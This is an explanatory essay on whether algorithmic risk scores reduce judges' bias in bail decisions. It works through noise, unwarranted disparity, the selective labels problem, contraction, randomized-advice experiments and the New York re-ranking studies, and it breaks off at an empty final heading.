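# Algorithmic Decision Aids and Human Bias When People Keep the Final Say

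## What would count as an algorithm reducing human bias?

An algorithmic decision aid gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case before they decide it. Judges use these aids when setting bail, child protection workers when handling reports of neglect, recruiters when sorting applications, and doctors when choosing whom to test. Some aids provide a risk score, a number that expresses the likelihood of an outcome such as a missed court date. Others apply a rule or threshold to the score and recommend an action. Either way, the person keeps the final say, meaning the authority to decide the case whatever the algorithm advises.

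The idea of algorithmic decision aids is about a century old, and American courts now use them routinely. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, listed four states and several large cities that used the same bail instrument, the Public Safety Assessment. Together with some smaller counties, these places had more than 66 million residents. Human judges mispredict, disagree with one another and treat racial groups differently, and a carefully built formula might correct some of that. Whether it does so when judges are free to ignore it depends a good deal on what one means by bias.

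### One bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at the first hearing after an arrest chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires one. The judge can read the charge and the record, listen to the lawyers and look at the defendant. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the Public Safety Assessment uses only nine factors, which cover criminal history and age but not race or gender. Its formula produces a six-level score for failing to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

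The judge then decides. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' experiment there, a judge who was given the recommendation still decided against it in about a quarter of cases.

Some departures of this kind may rest on facts that no formula had. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a defendant who had missed a court date told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate released him without requiring money up front. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the defendant's explanation in the magistrate's written reasons on a court form. The county's data did not include it.

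### What the judge knows and what the formula uses

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, offer a notation that fits both courtrooms. Let Y be the outcome to predict, such as whether the defendant will miss court. X is the recorded facts available to both the judge and the formula, such as age, charges and past convictions. U is private information that only the judge has, like the custody story or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, meaning things that sway the judge but have little or nothing to do with Y, like fatigue or a defendant's manner. The formula's prediction is *f*(X), and the judge's is *g*(X, U, ε).

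*f* has no noise in this sense because it always returns the same number for the same X. X itself can still be wrong. For example, Manchanda and colleagues found a form on which someone had ticked more than one type of bail order. Judges pick up both U and ε from what they see in the room. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of private information and demeanour as an example of noise, and the two must often be hard to tell apart in a short hearing. An aid that persuades judges to discount what they see will probably remove some private information along with some noise.

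The notation distinguishes three ways of deciding a case. A human-only decision comes from *g*(X, U, ε), and the person doesn't see the algorithm's score. An algorithm-only decision follows the formula automatically, for example by imposing cash bail whenever *f*(X) passes the threshold. In a combined decision, the person has *f*(X) as well as X and U, and her judgment is still subject to the noise ε. She is free to defer to the score, ignore it, or move her own estimate partway toward it. She may also have aims that Y leaves out, such as a sentencing judge's concern for just punishment as well as reoffending.

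Where the law requires a human decision, a county considering an aid needs to compare the decisions people make with the aid to those they make without it. The algorithm alone, *f*(X), can be more accurate than people alone, *g*(X, U, ε), without the aid improving people's decisions. The algorithm-only process is still worth measuring, because comparing it with the combined process shows how much better or worse decisions are when people keep the final say.

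### Three faults with one name

People use "bias" for at least three different faults, and an aid can reduce one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

The first is systematic prediction error, where judges get cases wrong in ways one could have identified beforehand, for instance by leaning too heavily on the current charge. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study from Essex County, New Jersey, in which judges wrote down in 1977 and 1978 how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what the defendants had actually done was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This shows poor forecasting but doesn't quite prove systematic error, because noise and the difficulty of predicting anyone's behaviour over two decades would also lower the correlation.

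Noise is variation in decisions caused by things irrelevant to the case. In one study that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe, Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and judges who had studied there reacted more strongly. The identity of the judge is also irrelevant to the case, and it seems to matter far more. Manchanda and colleagues matched each of 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 Harris County magistrates with others that had similar recorded facts. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for two different magistrates.

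Some of that disagreement may not be noise, because two cases that match on the recorded facts (X) may differ on unrecorded ones (U). Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 decisions that none of their best simple models could reproduce. In every one they found an error on the form, a charge from another county, or some detail that the data lacked, such as how violent a family assault had been. They excluded decisions of this kind before matching cases. So private information doesn't easily explain the 55 percent, though matching on recorded facts alone can't rule it out.

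The third fault is unequal treatment of groups, or more exactly, unwarranted disparity, which is a difference in how groups are treated among people who would have had the same outcome. A raw gap in release rates between Black and white defendants doesn't establish this, since the groups may differ in how often their members would miss court or reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report an estimate by the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull that discrimination accounts for around two thirds of the Black-white gap in release rates.

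Noise and unwarranted disparity can each occur without the other. If every judge in a court always applied the same harsher rule to one group, the court would have no noise but a large unwarranted disparity.

### Counting errors, and who bears them

To measure any of this one has to sort the mistakes. A false positive occurs when the judge imposes cash bail on somebody who would have caused no trouble if released. A false negative occurs when the judge releases somebody who then misses court or commits a crime. Dividing the false positives by everyone who would have caused no trouble gives the false positive rate. (Nobody observes what detained people would have done, so in practice researchers have to estimate it.)

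A lower threshold for cash bail produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The right threshold depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is, which statistics alone can't determine. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is also a poor guide on its own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 percent of the time.

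Another desirable property is calibration. A score is calibrated if about 10 percent of people with a predicted risk of 10 percent have the outcome, about 40 percent of those with a predicted risk of 40 percent do, and so on. It is calibrated across groups if this holds within each group, so that a given score corresponds to about the same risk in all of them.

A score can be calibrated across groups and also give them equal error rates only if the groups have the same outcome rate or the prediction is perfect. When more people in one group go on to have the outcome, calibrated scores are higher on average in that group, so a single threshold will generally flag a larger share of its members who don't go on to have the outcome. Moving the threshold for one group can equalize false positive rates, but false negative rates will then generally differ.

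Whether an algorithm appears biased can depend on the measure used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a review of 11 studies which found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour. The review compared how often people predicted to reoffend did so in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that its assessment might have been different if it had compared error rates.

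Accuracy and equality can also move in opposite directions. In an invented example, there are 200 defendants, 100 in each of two groups, and all of them would have come back to court if released.

| | Group A wrongly detained | Group B wrongly detained | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 20 | 24 | 44 | 4 |
| After the aid | 10 | 18 | 28 | 8 |

Suppose the aid leads to no extra offenders being released elsewhere in the caseload. Then decisions have become more accurate, with 16 fewer people wrongly detained, and both groups are better off. But wrongful detentions have fallen by half in group A and by only a quarter in group B. The gap between the groups has doubled, and it is an unwarranted disparity because all 200 people would have had the same outcome.

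The aid reduced error and increased inequality, and it seems better to report both numbers than to decide whether it reduced bias overall. The gap alone would be a bad target, because a court could close the original gap by wrongly detaining four more people from group A. Reporting only the total error would hide that group B got the smaller share of the improvement.

### An old result about formulas and experts

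Psychologists long ago settled the narrower question of whether experts or simple statistical rules forecast better when both have the same information. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl found that the rules were seldom worse and often better. The earliest study he found was of parole in Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable factor on a list of 21. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess compared this point count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists in 1928. Among prisoners judged unlikely to violate parole, the first psychiatrist was right in 85 percent of cases, the second in 80 percent and the point count in 86 percent. Among those judged likely to violate it, the figures were 30, 51 and 51 percent. The point count also covered every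 prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the standard summary of the later evidence, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical rules were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. They clearly beat the experts in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and were close in most of the rest. Courts may not be the best example of this advantage, though. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) note in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* that the three reoffending studies in that collection that measured accuracy all found people and formulas about equally accurate.

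Recht argues that the general pattern is close to true by definition. Suppose Y happens for a share *q* of the people with the same recorded facts. A forecaster who has only those facts must give them all the same prediction *p*. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance between *p* and the outcome (1 if Y happens, 0 if not), the average penalty in the group is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's rate, and past rates estimate it well so long as the future resembles the past. An expert limited to the same facts can match that forecast but cannot beat it.

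The argument holds only under four conditions: there are few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, the person and the algorithm have the same facts, and the score is based on averages. Meehl knew that the third condition excludes cases where a person has relevant facts that the statistical table lacks. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the table.

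In the notation above, Meehl's contest compares *f*(X) with *g*(X, ε) and leaves out U. A bail hearing includes U, as well as a combined decision by the judge and the formula, which the contest did not test. Suppose the formula is better than the judge on average. If she follows it only when she already agrees, her decisions stay the same. If she defers to it only in cases where she knows something important that it omits, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, her decisions get worse.

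Tan and colleagues compared two existing sets of predictions about whether 1,000 defendants would reoffend. One came from COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and the other from lay people recruited online, 20 of whom assessed each defendant. Both were right for 49 percent of the defendants and both were wrong for 19 percent. COMPAS alone was right for 16 percent, and the people alone were right for another 16 percent, so each was correct roughly 65 percent of the time. Someone who had both predictions and accepted the shared answer whenever they agreed could be correct for anywhere from 49 to 81 percent of the defendants, depending on how she settled the disagreements.

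Disagreements between the human and algorithmic predictions were hard to settle well. Tan and colleagues trained models to combine the two sets of predictions but gained only a little, because the recorded facts about the disputed defendants were much like those about the others. The people they recruited saw only recorded facts, however. A judge might do better because of U, or worse because of ε.

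Meehl's rule for experts who insist that a case is different was to count how often they are right when they say so. The same rule would suit judges who override a formula's score. In a bail court, though, the count is incomplete, because when a judge detains someone the formula would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done.

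## How can people and algorithms be compared when some outcomes are never seen?

A bail court's records lack outcomes only for the people the judge detained. If the judge releases someone whom the formula would have detained, the court eventually learns whether that person came back. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle at a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records for every loan its officers had approved, so it could easily check an algorithm that was stricter than the officers. It had no such records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the algorithm would have accepted, and those were the people who mattered if the company wanted to lend more widely.

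Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome an algorithm learns from, and here the decision determines whose outcome is recorded. Employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and doctors never see what the tests they didn't order would have shown.

Detained people's missing outcomes can be filled in with those of released people who have the same recorded facts, but this is unreliable when the judge had information that was not recorded. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Forty of them alarm the judge by how they behave in court, and half of those forty would offend if released, compared with one in ten of the other sixty. The judge detains the forty and releases the sixty, six of whom offend.

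An analyst who has only the records sees that 10 percent of the released defendants offended and applies that rate to everybody. The analyst would conclude that the judge locked up 36 harmless people to prevent four offences, and that a formula that released all 100 defendants would have allowed only ten offences. In fact, the judge prevented 20 offences, and the formula would have allowed 26.

The repair would have worked if the judge had detained the forty because she was tired. If her alarm had led her to detain the safer people, the repair would have erred in the other direction. So it is reliable only if the judge's choices are unrelated to risk among people with the same recorded facts, and whether they are is a large part of what the researcher wants to find out. Another repair, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), fills in a bad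 outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that the decision-makers are right when they agree, and the researcher is testing whether they are right.

### An outcome that leaves out part of the aim

Even if every outcome were known, comparing judges with an algorithm might be unfair to the judges, because the algorithm predicts one outcome and a judge may care about several. This is called the omitted payoff problem. Suppose an algorithm that predicts missed court dates gives a forgetful shoplifter a higher score than a man with perfect attendance who has threatened his former partner. A judge who detains the man and releases the shoplifter to protect the former partner will do worse than the algorithm on missed court dates, even though her aim was legitimate.

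The problem is smaller where the law gives judges a narrow task. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges there might still mind a violent arrest much more than a missed court date, but the results changed little when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

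This makes it less likely that the judges were accepting more of one kind of misconduct to reduce another, but it can't rule out an aim that nobody recorded. Angelova and colleagues also point out that the comparison is harder in sentencing and college admissions, where people may lawfully pursue several aims.

### Contraction

Courts often have some judges who release nearly everyone and others who are much stricter. If cases go to judges at random, every judge gets roughly the same mix of defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses the lenient judges' records to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had released fewer of the same defendants.

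In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and 18 of them offend. A researcher ranks the 90 by risk score and marks the 20 riskiest for detention. According to the records, nine of those 20 offended, so detaining them would have left 70 people released, nine of whom offended. A strict judge in the same court also releases 70 of her 100 defendants, but 12 of them offend.

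The researcher did not have to guess any outcome, because the algorithm detained only people whom the lenient judge had released. The algorithm's nine offences should be compared with the strict judge's 12, since both figures come from releasing 70 people. Comparing the nine with the lenient judge's 18 would prove very little, because anyone can reduce offending by detaining more people. Detaining 20 more people at random would cut the lenient judge's 18 offences to about 14, so the strict judge did slightly better than chance and the algorithm did better still.

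Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate also separates skill from preference. A judge who worries more about crime will detain more people, but that doesn't make her a worse forecaster. If she ranked defendants as the algorithm does but released fewer of them, an algorithm set to her release rate would release the same people, so the offending rates would be equal.

A weakness of contraction is that it tests the algorithm only on cases the lenient judge released. Her ten detentions stay in place, so the nine offences reflect both her decisions and the algorithm's. She may have detained those ten because of information the algorithm lacked. If the algorithm on its own would have released all ten, and all ten would have offended, its total could be as high as 19. The method also gives no estimate for release rates above the lenient judge's 90 percent, and with only 100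 cases per judge, a difference between nine and 12 offences could easily be luck.

Researchers have used contraction on bail records, where it suggested that algorithms could outperform some judges, and have extended it to immigration detention. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, which recounts these studies, calls the method a heuristic. It estimates what would happen if a court carried out the algorithm's extra detentions, but not what judges would do if they saw the scores and could ignore them.

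### Extrapolation across judges

Angelova and colleagues had records from a court where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, so they could compare the decisions judges made with the algorithm's help to those the algorithm would have made alone. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges worked in shifts, and defendants arrested at the same place and time were assigned to them almost at random.

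Their method starts with a score cutoff. If the algorithm releases everyone at or below the cutoff, its misconduct rate is the average for that whole group, including the people judges detained. Because cases are randomly assigned, this average is the same in every judge's caseload, apart from chance. Researchers can therefore measure it using any judge who releases the entire group, whether she is lenient with all defendants or follows the recommendation for this group and is strict with everyone else.

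Often no judge releases everyone in the low-score group, so the researchers extrapolate. In an invented example, three judges release 80, 90 and 95 percent of the group, and 11, 12 and 12.5 percent of the people they release offend. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 13 percent if everyone in the group were released. The researchers repeat this at a series of cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70 percent up to 100. They then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

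The line is more trustworthy the closer the judges come to releasing everyone. The judge who releases 95 percent of the group leaves only 5 percent unseen. The group's true rate is 11.9 percent if none of those people would offend and 16.9 percent if all of them would. For the judge who releases 80 percent, the limits are 8.8 and 28.8 percent, which are too far apart to give a useful estimate.

The most lenient mid-Atlantic judges came close enough to releasing everyone, and at the lower scores at least one generally did. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and then the worst about the remaining defendants, which hardly changed their conclusions. When they instead made those assumptions about every detained person, without using the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything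 from 0 to 98 percent.

The estimate depends somewhat on the shape of the line. For all defendants, a straight line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, with a standard error of one percentage point, while a more flexible line gave 13.5 percent. Among the defendants whom judges released, the rate was 15.9 percent. Released defendants thus seem to have been slightly riskier than defendants in general, the reverse of the example with the alarmed judge, though the gap from the straight-line estimate is barely larger than its standard error. If the difference is real, using released defendants' outcomes to fill in the missing ones would have made the algorithm look worse than it was.

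The method does not assume, as many studies of randomly assigned judges do, that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that the standard form of this assumption fits only data in which all judges are equally skilled. Assuming equal skill would be odd in a study that measures skill, and in the mid-Atlantic city, judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates.

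Besides random assignment and a correctly specified aim, the method needs the relationship between release and misconduct to continue smoothly into the region with few or no judges. That seems reasonable in a court that releases 83 percent of defendants, but in one that releases half, the estimate would depend mostly on which line the researcher chose to extend.

Researchers can use the same idea to measure discrimination. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used random assignment in New York City to estimate the average misconduct risk of white defendants and of Black defendants. They then used those averages to estimate how much of the gap in release rates is due to discrimination.

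### Randomizing the advice

A court can also run an experiment that randomizes whether judges see the algorithm's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County for 1,891 first-arrest cases, with even odds in each case. This directly compares judges' decisions with and without the recommendation, and a judge makes every decision in both groups.

At first sight the experiment does nothing about the missing outcomes, since the judge detains people with and without the advice. But the part that nobody can see is the same size in both sets of cases, and it disappears when one subtracts one from the other. To see this, let *b* be the unknown share of defendants who would offend if released. (In Dane County "detained" has to mean "given cash bail", because some people pay and go home.) The court can count the false negatives:

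FN = P(released and offends)

The false positives are everyone detained except those who would have offended:

FP = P(detained) − P(detained and would offend)

Everybody who would offend is either released or detained. The last term is therefore *b* − FN, and substituting it gives

FP = P(detained) − *b* + FN

Since *b* is unknown, so is the number of false positives. Random allocation, however, makes *b* the same with and without the advice, apart from chance. Subtracting the equation for cases without advice from the equation for cases with it removes *b*:

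change in FP = change in P(detained) + change in FN

The court's records contain both quantities on the right. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it. The last two rows use two guesses about how many of each thousand would offend.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 340 | +40 |
| Released and offended | 140 | 120 | −20 |
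| Wrongly detained, if 200 would offend | 240 | 260 | +20 |
| Wrongly detained, if 300 would offend | 140 | 160 | +20 |

In this example, the number of wrongful detentions varies by 100 depending on the guess, but the advice adds 20 either way. The advice also prevents 20 offences, so the total number of mistakes stays the same.

If a wrongful detention counts half as much as an offence by a released person, the advice helps, and if it counts twice as much, the advice does harm. D'Amour notes that the two errors often hurt different people. A bad loan hurts the lender, whereas a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant, and nobody sees that mistake in the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the weight open and report the range of weights for which one way of deciding is better than another.

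The subtraction also works within each racial group, but it doesn't show how much each group's false positive rate changes. Suppose the advice adds five wrongful detentions per 100 defendants in each of two groups, and that 90 of every 100 people in one group would not offend, compared with 60 in the other. The false positive rate then rises by 5.6 percentage points in the first group and 8.3 in the second. The court doesn't know the 90 and the 60, so the experiment alone can't establish how unequally the extra detentions affect the groups.

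This method requires weaker assumptions than the others. Researchers don't need to know why the judge decided as she did, so information that only she had doesn't bias the results. The method does assume that the advice affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant his score and he behaved differently as a result. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. This assumption seems more doubtful, because a judge who sees scores in half her cases may start to follow the formula's approach in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to limit this spillover. They found no significant change in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

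### Why the algorithm alone leaves a range

In the experiment, the algorithm never decided a case by itself. Because it is a formula, a researcher can still work out what it would have recommended in every case. But when it would have released someone whom the judge detained, the researcher can't observe what that person would have done if released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report on 943 cases that the judge in Dane County decided without the advice. In 195 of them, she set a signature bond when the formula would have recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did. In another 89, she set cash bail when the formula would have recommended a signature bond, so no one knows what those people would have done if released on one. The judge was right in all 89 cases if everyone would have offended, and the formula was right in all 89 if no one would have. The difference between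 their error rates is therefore uncertain by 178 cases out of 943, or about 19 percentage points.

Combining the two halves of the experiment narrows the range. Suppose the formula would release 600 of every 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 500 of those 600, of whom 80 offend and 420 do not. The outcomes of the other 100 are unknown, so between 80 and 180 of the 600 would offend. With advice, she releases 520, of whom 70 offend and 450 do not, so the range is 70 to 150. Both halves contain the same kind of defendants, so at least 80 of the 600 would offend and at least 450 would not, which gives a combined range of 80 to 150. D'Amour points out that this improves on the older practice of using only the more lenient set of decisions, which here would leave 80 outcomes unknown instead of 70.

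Narrowing the bounds further requires an assumption about how the judge decides. Extrapolation across judges produces a single number because it makes such an assumption, about the shape of the line. The bounds reflect more accurately what the records contain, but they may be too wide to show whether the judge or the algorithm does better.

Their width depends on the algorithm being tested. The unknown cases are people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would release, so a harsh algorithm leaves few of them and a lenient one leaves many. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of algorithm that someone hoping to reduce the jail population would want to try. The same calculation works for algorithms that played no part in the experiment, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, on the Dane County cases.

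### Arrests, and aims beyond prediction

Every method above treats the recorded outcome as the true one. The studies in the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County both measured new crime by new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses separate symbols for the recorded outcome, such as readers' ratings of an online comment, and the outcome people care about, such as whether the comment is really toxic.

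Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods would commit a crime if released, and the police would arrest 10 of those 20 in one neighbourhood but only 5 in the other. An algorithm that learns from arrests will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Its scores will look perfectly calibrated, because the researcher also checks them against arrests. A judge who treats the two neighbourhoods alike is right about crime but will score as the worse forecaster. Randomizing the advice doesn't help, because the subtraction removes only the unknown rate of arrest. Missed court dates are probably a safer measure, because the court observes them itself.

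More data may not help either. In the example, adding a defendant's address would improve the prediction of arrests but make the score a worse guide to crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that an algorithm should have all the available information, because useful facts improve the prediction and useless ones drop out. This is sensible advice when the goal is to predict what the records contain.

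All three methods also leave the omitted payoff unsolved, since a decision may serve purposes that the measured outcome doesn't capture. A narrower problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, remains too. Their measure depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. Some people would offend on a signature bond but not on cash bail, while others would offend either way, for instance after paying bail and being released. Telling these groups apart requires stronger assumptions than the experiment provides. The measure therefore counts cash bail as a correct decision even for someone who would offend either way, although it prevents nothing in that case.

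## Does better prediction correct human bias or inherit it?

Supporters of giving judges a risk score see bail as a forecasting problem. The law requires judges to predict what a defendant will do if released, so a bad decision is usually a bad forecast. Judges give too much weight to facts that stand out, and they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. A formula fitted to many thousands of past cases weighs each recorded fact by how well it has predicted the outcome, so it should rank defendants by risk more accurately than judges do. If a court detained as many people as before but chose those ranked riskiest, fewer defendants would miss court dates. The court would also release low-risk people whom judges had been detaining, and if many of them were Black, the racial disparity in detention would shrink.

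Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a formula will correct human bias, because the formula learns from records that police, courts and earlier judges produced. If those records describe one group less accurately than another, a formula that fits them more closely may reproduce the old disparity.

### Re-ranking New York's defendants

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested the argument on the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 percent of them, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so the algorithm also predicted missed court dates. The study calls this outcome "crime" for short, including in its headline figures.

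The algorithm used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, and predicts the average outcome in each resulting group. One small tree predicts poorly, so the method adds a second tree fitted to the errors of the first, a third fitted to the errors that remain, and so on. With enough trees, the model could match its training cases perfectly by fitting patterns that arose by chance. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that the usual safeguard is to fit the model on one part of the data and test it on another. The New York model used the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age, but not race or gender.

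Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those they released missed court. Strict judges were not much better at finding these people. The most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, but the extra people whom the strict judges detained came from all over the risk range. If judges had agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom the lenient judges released.

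Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that detained people strictly in order of predicted risk. With the same share of defendants in jail, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7 percent. With the same number of missed dates, the share of defendants in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent. Per 1,000 defendants, that comes to roughly the following:

| | Detained | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
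| Algorithm, same number detained | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed dates | 153 | 113 |

Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe how people whom judges had detained would have behaved if the algorithm had released them, so they used the outcomes of released people with the same recorded facts. They then repeated the simulation assuming that detained defendants were riskier than they looked, and the gains shrank but did not disappear. The algorithm also did better than the judges when compared using contraction.

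At the judges' jail rate, the algorithm would have barely changed the racial make-up of the people detained. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 89 percent of those the judges detained and 90 percent of those the algorithm would have detained. When Kleinberg and colleagues required the algorithm to match the racial make-up of the judges' jail population, missed court dates still fell by almost as much. Under a tighter limit, which capped each group's share at its share under the judges or its share of all defendants, whichever was lower, the reduction was still about 23 percent. When they used the algorithm to reduce detention rather than missed court dates, detention fell by about 41 percent for Black defendants and 45 percent for Hispanic defendants.

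The more accurate ranking made it possible to reduce the disparity with little trade-off, but someone had to choose to do so. The figures are raw shares, so they don't measure unwarranted disparity.

The judges' errors followed a pattern that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named "Current Offense Bias" in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). Judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. The charge is the most prominent fact at the hearing and does help predict risk, but judges seem to give it far too much weight and other evidence, such as a long history of missed court dates, too little.

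Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. It learned which defendants judges tended to release, but nothing about what those defendants did afterwards. A court that followed this model would have done better than the real judges at the same release rate. The model copied the judges' habits, presumably including their excessive attention to the charge, but left out whatever made a judge depart from those habits in a particular case, whether private information (U in the earlier notation) or noise such as a bad mood (ε). Decisions improved without either, so on average the noise did more harm than the private information did good. There may still be judges, or kinds of case, for which the private information was worth having.

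All of these gains come from a simulation in which the court always follows the algorithm. No judge in the study saw a score, so the figures of 24.7 and 41.9 percent measure the room for improvement in New York, not what an aid would achieve there.

### Mistakes that no preference can explain

The judges may not have been making mistakes. They may have disliked releasing people who faced serious charges, whatever the chance of a missed court date, or known things about the defendants that the records omit. In a report on New York judges, the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) uses "systematic prediction mistake" only for decisions that come from misjudging the risk of groups of defendants who share the same recorded facts, not from the judge's own preferences about who should face bail. This distinction is hard to apply because only the judge knows those preferences.

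*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows how to test for prediction mistakes without knowing a decision maker's exact preferences. Suppose a judge wants to prevent missed court dates, dislikes detaining people, and treats defendants of the same race alike if she thinks they are equally likely to miss court. For each race, she then has some cutoff *t* that stays the same whatever else she sees in the courtroom. She detains defendants whose risk she puts above *t* and releases the rest. If her beliefs are accurate, then in any group of defendants of that race, those she releases must miss court at a rate of *t* or lower, and those she detains must have an average risk of *t* or higher.

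In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 11 of them miss court. A more lenient colleague releases 95 of every 100, and 12 miss court. Even if the five he detains would all have missed court, the total for his 100 can't be more than 17. The two judges get the same mix of cases, so the same limit applies to the stricter judge's 100, and at most six of the 20 she detains would have missed court, or 30 percent. Yet she releases half of the defendants who have often missed court before, and 50 percent of those she releases miss court again.

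No single cutoff can explain the judge's decisions, because it would have to be at least 50 percent to explain the releases and at most 30 percent to explain the detentions. This is true whatever private information she had. She could have swapped some of the defendants she released for some of those she detained and had fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail.

The test needs an assumption about which facts a judge may care about for their own sake. The example assumed that race could matter in itself and that a record of missed court dates could matter only as a sign of risk. If every fact could matter in itself, or if detained people could have any level of risk, no pattern of decisions would ever count as a mistake. Similarly, Current Offense Bias, the overweighting of the charge, is a forecasting error only if judges are not supposed to punish people for the charge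 before trial.

Under several versions of the assumption, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes. The other judges may also have made systematic mistakes, since the test detects only errors that no permitted preference or private information could explain. The judges who failed the test underreacted to risk. Their beliefs differed too little between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants, and the evidence of their mistakes came from those two extremes.

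In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm and scored the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. Where the outcomes of detained people were unknown, he assumed the worst that the data allowed. Replacing the judges' decisions only at the two extremes never made the score worse and improved it by up to 20 percent. Replacing all of their decisions had mixed effects. Under some weightings, the algorithm's worst-case score was up to 25 percent worse than the judges' score.

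That doesn't contradict the New York simulation, since a worst-case loss is only a possibility, but it narrows the conclusion. Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all the judges pooled, which supports conclusions about mistakes only if judges share the same preferences and have equally good private information. When he examined judges one at a time and dropped those assumptions, he found safe gains only in the clearest cases. In the middle of the risk range, a judge's private information may well be worth as much as the formula's consistency.

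### Untrained people against a commercial tool

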